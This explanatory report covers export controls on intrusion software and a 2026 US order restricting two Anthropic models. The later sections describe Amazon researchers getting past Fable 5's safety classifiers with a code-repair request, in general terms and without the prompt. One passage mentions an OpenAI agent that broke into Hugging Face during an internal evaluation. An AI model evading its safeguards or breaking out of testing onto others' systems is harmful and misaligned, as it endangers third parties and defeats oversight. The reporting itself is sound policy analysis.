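Even that harm may have come from a misunderstanding, given how narrowly British officials read the control. The passage that worried Willcox was clause (b) of the definition, which did not by itself mean that a program needed a licence. He had no easy way to find this out, because the customs authority referred him to the business department without clarifying anything. Britain's Export Control Organisation published guidance on intrusion software that August, after the dissertation had appeared. According to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, the guidance was not legally binding and advised exporters to take legal advice, which a company like HP can afford but a student usually can't.

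Neither HP nor Willcox reported that an official had refused them anything. Both cases fit well with what a security researcher's blog post, *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security*, had predicted in May 2015. The post argued that the controls gave governments a power over public research that "need not be exercised" to discourage it.

These two cases also show why the effect is hard to measure. The public heard about one because the contest was famous, and about the other because Willcox wrote a blog post. Someone who quietly drops a project, or decides not to write to a colleague in Brazil, leaves no record. Four years after the European controls took effect, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) still described harm to academic research as a possibility.

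A large hidden harm seems unlikely, though. The industry spent two years trying to get the text changed and had good reason to publicise European examples. Threatpost, which was sympathetic to the researchers, described Willcox's dissertation as one of the few publicly reported casualties. If the controls had regularly stopped European companies from fixing flaws, more of those companies would probably have complained in public.

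### How many licences governments issued

Bromley and Maletta collected official figures for the EU from the European Commission's reports, and the *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) adds a figure for 2024.

| Year | Intrusion software items, all reporting EU states |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 licences |
| 2016 | 25 licences |
| 2017 | 16 licences |
| 2018 | 13 licences |
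| 2019 | 8 licences |
| 2020 | 10 licences |
| 2021 | 11 licences |
| 2022 | 20 applications |
| 2024 | 18 applications |

The total was 90 licences in the first seven years, while Google alone had expected to need thousands under the American draft. With so few licences, the European control plainly did not work the way Google feared the American one would.

Part of the explanation is that European officials read the text more narrowly. European law also requires fewer licences. Companies can generally send these items between EU countries without a licence, and a general authorisation now covering ten friendly destinations, including the United States and Japan, spares exporters many individual applications. The BIS draft offered almost no such relief.

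The licensing figures may also be low because people ignored the rule or had never heard of it. Enforcement was probably light, because an exploit explained by email doesn't pass through customs. Enforcing controls on software and knowledge sent electronically requires skills such as digital forensics, which Bromley and Maletta say smaller states may lack. According to the European Commission, EU member states had the equivalent of 415 full-time staff in 2024 to administer controls on more than 1,800 kinds of item. The licensing figures would not include researchers who broke the rule unnoticed or those whose work fell outside it. The low numbers are therefore weak evidence about how many people the rule covered, although they are good evidence that few went through the licensing process.

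The figures also don't identify the applicants. Some governments seem to apply the control to advanced penetration-testing tools, so some of the 90 licences may have gone to defenders. The yearly average fell from about 15 to about 10 after the EU adopted the exemptions in late 2018, as one would expect if defenders had been applying for licences to discuss vulnerabilities. But with numbers this small, a small drop in spyware contracts would have the same effect.

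Refusals better show whether the control stopped anything. Bromley and Maletta report that in 2017 EU governments refused 13 exports of intrusion items and licensed 16, so they turned down nearly half. For equipment that intercepts or jams mobile phones, they refused 20 and licensed 168. Officials were evidently much warier of intrusion tools than of other surveillance equipment, at least in that year. It is unknown whether they were turning away spyware firms or makers of testing tools.

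This strictness did not last, or at least does not show in the later totals, which combine all surveillance items. In 2019 EU governments refused 81 exports and licensed 44. In 2024 they refused 13 and issued 293 licences, according to the European Commission. Officials may have become more permissive, or exporters may have stopped applying where they expected a refusal. Reporting is also incomplete. Only 14 member states supplied figures on surveillance items for 2022.

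### What happened to the spyware firms

FinFisher, which made the program used against the Bahraini activists, is the best example of a spyware company hurt by a control. In 2019 Reporters Without Borders, the news site netzpolitik.org and two legal organisations filed a criminal complaint in Germany accusing the company of exporting FinSpy to Turkey without a licence. Investigators searched its offices in 2020. The company went insolvent and closed in early 2022, after prosecutors moved to seize its money. In 2023 the Munich prosecutors charged four former managers over a contract from early 2015 to supply Turkey's intelligence service for about €5 million.

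The case depended on the licence requirement, because the alleged crime was exporting without a licence. The timing suggests that the investigation caused the company to close, though it may have had other troubles, since its internal files had leaked in 2014. The remedy was also slow. The company closed seven years after the contract, and outside groups had to find the evidence and bring it to the prosecutors.

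Bromley and Maletta cite reports that FinFisher tried to avoid the controls by moving its spyware work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. If so, the move did not stop German prosecutors from pursuing its managers. Other companies in the field stayed and complied. One European maker of network surveillance systems saw an advantage in export control because it could bring more political and economic support from the company's own government.

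Italy treated Hacking Team much more gently at first. In 2015, three years after Citizen Lab published its findings about the company's product, the Italian economic ministry gave the company a global licence, which let it sell to many countries without applying separately for each customer. The ministry revoked the licence in 2016, and from then on Hacking Team had to apply for each sale outside the EU. But The Correspondent's *How European spy technology falls into the wrong hands*, an investigation from early 2017, found both Hacking Team and the Gamma group still in business.

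The same investigation found that EU governments had approved exports of surveillance technology at least 317 times, and about a third of these approvals were for countries classed as "not free". Most were probably for phone-interception systems, which outnumber intrusion tools in the official figures. The approvals are still relevant to spyware because the same national authorities decide on both kinds of export, and licensing can restrain spyware only if officials are prepared to refuse a sale.

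More recent cases suggest that governments often license exports that the controls would have let them block. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the company Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) traced exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The Bulgarian licences went to a company called Circles, according to Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026). Tal Dilian, who co-founded Circles, later founded Intellexa. The Next Web's *Leaked licences show Bulgaria greenlit surveillance exports to governments accused of repression* reported that a Greek court convicted him and three others in February 2026 and sentenced each to eight years in prison.

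Since 2021, EU law has directed governments to consider the human rights risk of such exports and required the Commission to publish data about them. But the Commission's guidelines have member states report the items and the destinations separately, so a reader can learn that somebody exported intrusion software and that somebody exported to Rwanda, but usually not whether these were the same sale. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies were exporting these items that combined figures could reveal their identity. That may be true, but separate reporting prevents outsiders from checking whether the control is doing what its supporters wanted.

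Export controls also do not restrict domestic use. According to Korzak, a European Parliament inquiry found in 2023 that several EU governments, which were themselves responsible for restricting spyware exports, had used the Israeli-made Pegasus spyware in violation of EU law.

### Did the firms simply move?

The *Mythical Beasts* project at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries across borders to get around restrictions. The think tank's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) gives the example of QuaDream, an Israeli vendor that opened a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after export controls restricted it at home. In late 2014, just before the EU controls took effect, the French exploit seller VUPEN announced that it was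 closing its French operations and moving to Singapore, which Threatpost noted was outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

These moves are evidence that the controls burdened the vendors, because a company is unlikely to set up a foreign subsidiary to escape a rule that doesn't hinder it. They are also evidence that the burden was often bearable. But companies also open foreign offices for tax and sales reasons, so these moves may not all have been responses to the controls.

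Membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor guide to where a spyware vendor can escape its control list. Bromley and Maletta found 43 companies making spyware in 2025. Eighteen were in non-member states, 11 of them in Israel, but almost all of these states, including Singapore, have put the list into their own law. Only two of the 43 companies, both in China, were in a country that neither belonged to the arrangement nor applied its list, though the count probably misses some companies in China and Russia, where sources are scarcer. A vendor that moves therefore seldom escapes the list entirely, but it deals with different officials and sometimes a weaker version of the rule. Korzak says that Israel's controls on intrusion software, for example, are less strict than the Wassenaar text, and that companies can easily avoid licensing requirements by moving offices.

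The dispute in the United States delayed adoption there. Korzak argues that the long gap between European and American adoption limited what the controls could achieve, and that for several years cybersecurity concerns overshadowed the human rights concerns behind them. The dispute probably had little direct effect on sales, since Bromley and Maletta found only one American company making spyware. It had a larger effect on diplomacy, because the members spent the years until 2017 arguing over how to fix a control they had already agreed on.

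Evidence from Europe and Japan suggests that the 2013 controls did modest harm and modest good. The known harm to defenders came more from uncertainty than from refused licences, and clear, binding guidance issued before the rule took effect might have prevented most of it. The good depended on governments being willing to refuse a sale or prosecute a seller, as Germany was with FinFisher. Narrower wording would have helped Willcox, but it would not have stopped Greece from licensing Predator.

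## What happened when the United States restricted two AI models in June 2026?

The American proposal of 2015 never took effect, and the European controls led to about a dozen licences a year. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two AI models, and within five hours their developer had switched both off for all customers worldwide. The department lifted the restriction eighteen days later. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

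### One model, two products

Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public and had classifiers that blocked requests that looked like hacking. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless as well.

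The caution began in April, when Anthropic announced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and judged it too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Mythos could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades, then combine them into a working attack without help. Mythos was also the first model to complete both simulated networks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune.

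Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. It called this programme Project Glasswing and soon added about 40 more American companies. Giving vetted users stronger capabilities or weaker safeguards than the public is usually called tiered access. Foreign governments and companies also wanted access. In the spring, Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

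Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, the administration labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which kept its models out of defence contracts, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 launched, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. The agencies had until August, so the scheme did not yet exist at the launch.

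### From the launch to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found that a request for ordinary code repair could make Fable 5 produce output that its safeguards should have withheld. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House on Thursday 11 June.

Accounts differ on how that came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy happened to mention the finding during a call about something else. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett (*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, 2026) that the administration had asked for feedback. Jassy then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and, according to Herrera and Nolan, stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

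Senior officials met on Friday morning and reached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, early that afternoon. Over three calls, he argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a general one. The officials wanted him to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the Commerce Department set a deadline of 90 minutes. Anthropic announced its eventual fix, a newly trained classifier, eighteen days later, so withdrawal was probably the only demand it could have met within 90 minutes.

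At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item or transaction, and it takes effect at once, without a public rule. The Commerce Department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic would need a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reproduced the wording from Bloomberg. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

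Reports disagreed about whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for them. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that he feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both reports may be fair. Lutnick had to mention that risk because he relied on a regulation about military intelligence, but, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out, he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

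The department's power to do this is contested. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible, but Harvard Law Review doubted that answering a foreigner's question counts as "releasing" a model when the user never receives its code or weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made the same argument.

The letter covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreign citizens inside the United States. Anthropic was serving the public over the internet and said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. By 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, although the letter did not order it to cut them off. Under the 2015 draft, a company could at least have worked out which conversations needed a licence, since an employer usually knows which of its engineers are foreign citizens.

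Anthropic said the recall affected a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though its older models stayed available. The Glasswing partners also lost Mythos 5, which is odd if the bypass was the only concern, because Mythos 5 mostly lacked the safeguards that were bypassed. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein noted that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

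### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The press reported that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. He wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations he listed in an annex to his letter, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department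 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and it was not clear how Anthropic had resolved his concerns. Fable 5 remained restricted, and the public still had no access to it, although it was the version with more safeguards.

On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models. In a letter seen by Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times, he wrote that Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique but also stopped harmless requests more often.

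The end of the licence requirement did not immediately restore everyone's access. On 30 June, Anthropic said that it had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad. A foreign company that had been using the model to check its software might no longer have faced a legal obstacle, but it still had to wait for Anthropic and the government to agree. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power to test them.

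The administration put similar pressure on OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. On the day of the first easing, OpenAI released the model to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI and crypto czar, gave the fullest public defence the day after the shutdown. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and by Sacks's account he refused. Tom's Hardware reported that the government then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift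 it once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

There is a reasonable argument for the restrictions. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, and it could offer Fable 5 widely only because of the safeguards. If someone gets past those safeguards within days of the launch, officials have reason to worry about what the next person will get, even if the first result is minor. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge how far the bypass went.

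Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, answered questions about the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risk of spreading the model, and that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since a strong safeguard may still leave a risk that officials will not accept. The centre's own assessment would be better evidence than either party's summary of it.

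Kessler also confirmed that the decision had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said an "is informed" letter did not need their formal approval. He may be right about the law, but this means that a licence for one foreign customer could have received a wider formal review than the decision to require licences for all of them.

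Besides the bypass, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The Washington Post reported that one of the organisations Anthropic had added to its list was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said that some weeks before the launch, the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm at the government's request. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the export controls.

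This concern would help explain why the order included Mythos 5, and why American institutions regained access first. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's finding may have affected the timing of the controls more than the decision to impose them.

An official gave Axios another explanation on the first evening. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

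Each of these explanations implies a different way to end the restriction. Anthropic could repair a classifier and remove a doubtful partner from its list, but it could not secure the government's computers. In his letter, Lutnick said only that the requirement would last "until further notice". On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the US House of Representatives (2026) asked him what criteria he would use to lift it. One of them, Ted Lieu, had also signed the 2015 congressional letter about the draft rule.

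Many people suspected that the quarrel with the Pentagon had influenced the decision. Sacks denied it, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models in the same way. According to Kahn, an unnamed source complained to Axios that Anthropic had shown Amazon's findings to an outside expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". Such remarks make it harder to believe that the decision was purely technical. But the later request to OpenAI, which had no such feud with the administration, suggests that officials were worried about the capability itself, even if hostility made them quicker to compel Anthropic.

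### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied on the evening of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the finding a narrow jailbreak and said it exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that would open up a wide range of hacking abilities.

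Anthropic also objected to the standard. It suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, applying that standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and Amodei had argued for such a power days earlier. It wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence, and said it had so far received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

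On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. It had not mentioned this in its first statement. Anthropic said every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. It also said the technique gave no access to the abilities that set Mythos apart.

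These tests are relevant, but they address a narrower question than the government's. If a weaker model can do everything that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, then those particular results gave attackers little they lacked. But a determined attacker might have got more from the same approach. Anthropic denies this. It knows its model best, but it also had a large financial interest in the answer, because it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, at a valuation of more than $900 billion.

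There was little independent evidence. Anthropic gave the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and had earlier set up Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read it. She agreed with Anthropic that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work, and added that nobody could meaningfully fix it without making the model worse for defenders.

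### The security profession objects

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. The letter had 54 signatories at the start, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. Kahn put the number at about 100 on Monday, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put it at nearly 150 by Tuesday.

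The signatories asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. They accepted that AI had made it much easier to find and exploit flaws and that the Mythos models were "quite good" at both. But they denied that these models were "uniquely good", because many signatories used other companies' models and open ones for the same work every day. They also argued that a model that writes secure code must be able to recognise insecure code. They added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous.

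Not all of them wanted AI regulation, but they agreed that any rules should rest on scientific evaluation, go through democratic rule-making and restrict no more than safety requires. They also agreed that developers should have time to fix a problem before the government acts.

The letter is good evidence of what working defenders thought they were losing, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself because, as Moussouris acknowledged, most signatories had not read Amazon's paper. They relied on their understanding of it and on their experience with similar models.

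Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the groups behind the joint submission of 2015, signed in a personal capacity. Moussouris, another signatory, had belonged to the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the Wassenaar text and helped to win the exemptions for defenders. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the 2013 language was so broad that it "inadvertently" put vulnerability disclosure and incident response under export control. She argued that restricting the AI models had the same unintended effect of harming defence, "while doing nothing to impede attackers".

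She is right that in both cases the government restricted defensive work along with attacks. Officials in 2026 objected to a model helping to repair code because that help can also show an attacker where the code is weak. Her statement that the old text threatened "catastrophic delays" is a little too dramatic, since the known harm was modest in the years when European countries applied it without the exemptions. The claim that the AI restriction did nothing to impede attackers is also too strong, because attackers lost Fable 5 too. How much that mattered depends on what else they could use.

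### The two episodes side by side

| | Draft rule of 2015 | Letter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Published as a draft, never in force | Private letter, in force at once |
| Consultation | Two months, 264 public comments | Calls with the company that day, no public comment |
| Scope | A class of tools and knowledge, from any exporter, to everywhere but Canada | Two named models from one company, to every country and foreign person |
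| Exemptions | Almost none, mainly for the US government | None at first, then a list of approved organisations |
| Time to reversal | Ten weeks to the promise of withdrawal | 14 days to partial easing, 18 to full lifting |

BIS learned about malware sandboxes and foreign subsidiaries through its voluntary consultation in 2015, before it had stopped anyone from using or sharing anything. In 2026 the department learned of similar objections only after the shutdown. An emergency may justify acting first, and two months of public comment would have been useless against a dangerous bypass already in circulation. But the department could have consulted other agencies over a weekend or asked a few outside experts for a confidential opinion.

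The letter was much more precise than the 2015 draft because it named the models it controlled, so nobody had to interpret a phrase like "standard execution path". But it was too broad in a different way, because it applied to every foreign person for every purpose. A Canadian hospital that used the model to summarise its correspondence lost access along with any foreign intelligence service. Meanwhile, models that Anthropic and the signatories considered able to do the same work, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stayed on sale. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* noted that the order also left out Daybreak, an OpenAI product for finding and fixing flaws.

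The restrictions could be reversed quickly because one official could lift them by writing to one company. Repairing the intrusion software control took years, partly because 41 states had to agree, but it produced a text that companies can read before they export. The eighteen days of private talks produced no such text. Lutnick had written on 26 June that he could adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He said this would apply to developers who did not follow the officially voluntary path in the June executive order.

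*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain those standards (US Senate, 2026). They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but warned that customers would avoid American models if access could end without notice. They also asked how a company could contest such an order, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release.

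## Can offensive cyber capability in AI be defined more precisely than intrusion software was?

The executive order of 2 June contains no public test that would answer the senators' question about jailbreaks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are covered.

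Legislators in California, Brussels and Congress have tried writing public definitions instead. None of these cleanly separates attack from defence. Measuring a model's skill more carefully probably won't change that, but it would settle some arguments that nobody could settle in 2015.

### A voluntary review with a secret test

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies as a covered frontier model. If the model qualifies, the developer may give agencies access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and then choose those partners together with the government. The order expressly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that this provision does not address export controls. Ten days after the signing, Lutnick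 used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Officials finished the framework by early August, but it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cited a Politico report in which people familiar with the plans said reviewers would look only at top-tier American models and exempt cheaper ones.

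A developer therefore has little to plan around or argue against. Wilson Sonsini observed that the government has to share its assessments only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for answering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the decision to let the NSA both write and apply the standard, because no outsider with technical expertise could catch its mistakes. It proposed federally funded research centres as independent assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. The 2015 definition was poor, but Bratus could at least go through it clause by clause and show BIS where it failed.

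The government can make the threshold public and keep the tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, pointed out that export rules have worked this way for decades, with published figures such as the bit length of encryption keys, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government's own methods stayed classified. Keeping the tests secret has some merit, because developers could train their models to score low on a published test, and the choice of tasks might reveal which kinds of attack the NSA finds most useful. Semafor's columnist also argued that the review's real purpose was to give the government a head start on what was coming, which it would want to keep private anyway.

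De Mooy is right that companies need such a figure, but hacking skill is much harder to express as one. A model has no property comparable to the length of an encryption key, which anybody can read off the specification and which doesn't depend on who uses the key.

The administration has since added other voluntary commitments. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls in areas such as cybersecurity, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By December officials had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. Neither step publicly defined advanced cyber capabilities.

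### Public wording in California and Europe

California's legislators first defined "dangerous capabilities" but later folded that definition into one of "catastrophic risk", and they excluded models below a threshold of training compute (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The threshold is 10^26 calculations used to train the model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

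That last condition makes the clause narrow. The clause probably doesn't apply if a criminal uses a model to find a flaw and write the exploit but launches the attack personally. The law also imposes fairly mild duties. According to Tam's *United States*, it has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's comparable law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

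The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models can meet some of these duties by following a voluntary code of practice from 2025, which names "cyber offence" as a risk they must assess. The code describes this risk more broadly than California does, including making attacks easier for people with little skill and making them more damaging, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities. Developers mostly choose their own tests and report to the European Commission's AI Office.

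A loose definition does less harm under the code than under BIS's proposed rule, because the code requires the developer to assess and reduce a risk but doesn't require anyone to get a licence to send a colleague the results. For the same reason, a penetration tester who might object that defenders need automated discovery would have a weaker case than against BIS.

### The bills before Congress

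Congress had passed none of the main proposals by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them and finds that under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed wording on cyber risk. Its July text, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same figures for deaths and damage as California's law and also covers cyberattacks without human oversight. It then adds models that give "assistance that is not publicly available" to somebody developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber weapon". California's list of weapons omits cyber weapons. The federal bill would therefore cover a model that helps a human attacker, if the help amounts to a cyber weapon. The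 Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Jacobs promised emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline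 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the Act's other measures would start only after 18 months, when the models it was drafted to address will be old.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, identifies models by training cost and revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that training must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and that an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the department's cybersecurity agency would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

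| Instrument | Status | What it measures | Who decides | Is the test public? | Provision for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | In force, voluntary | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | NSA director | No, classified | Early access for selected partners |
| EU code | In force, voluntary route to binding duties | Risk of "cyber offence" | Developer, under the AI Office | Description public, developer picks tests | No general exemption |
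| California law | In force | Compute, then catastrophic risk | Developer | Threshold public, developer picks tests | Leaves out publicly available information |
| FRONTIER | Bill, revised since July | Compute, spending and catastrophic risk (July text) | New regulator, with independent verifiers | Thresholds public, regulator would set evaluations | Leaves out publicly available help |
| MONITOR | Bill | Evaluations of advanced models | New regulator, with independent verifiers | Regulator would set evaluations | None known |
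| SAFE AI | Discussion draft | Compliance with government safety standards | Government evaluators and Commerce Secretary | Government would write standards | None known |
| AI Kill Switch | Bill in House committee | Training cost, revenue and a serious incident | Homeland Security | Money thresholds public, agency would write the rest | Leaves out incidents in structured testing |

Compute and cost are easy to check, and a developer can tell in advance whether a rule based on them applies, but they are poor measures of hacking skill. An expensive model meets the Kill Switch Act's cost test even if it is very bad at security work, while a cheap model trained specifically for break-ins does not.

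The Kill Switch Act's exemption for testing is also too broad. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As written, the bill might not have applied to that breach, which began during an internal evaluation with an unreleased model. It covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exemption sensibly protects people who test models, but it needs a limit for tests that escape onto other people's computers.

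### Why a test of attack skill also measures defence

A maintainer who hears that a program may contain a flaw first has to find it, then show that an attacker could really use it, because most programs have more bugs than anyone has time to fix. An attacker also takes these two steps. Only the maintainer then writes a repair and runs the same attack again to see whether it still works.

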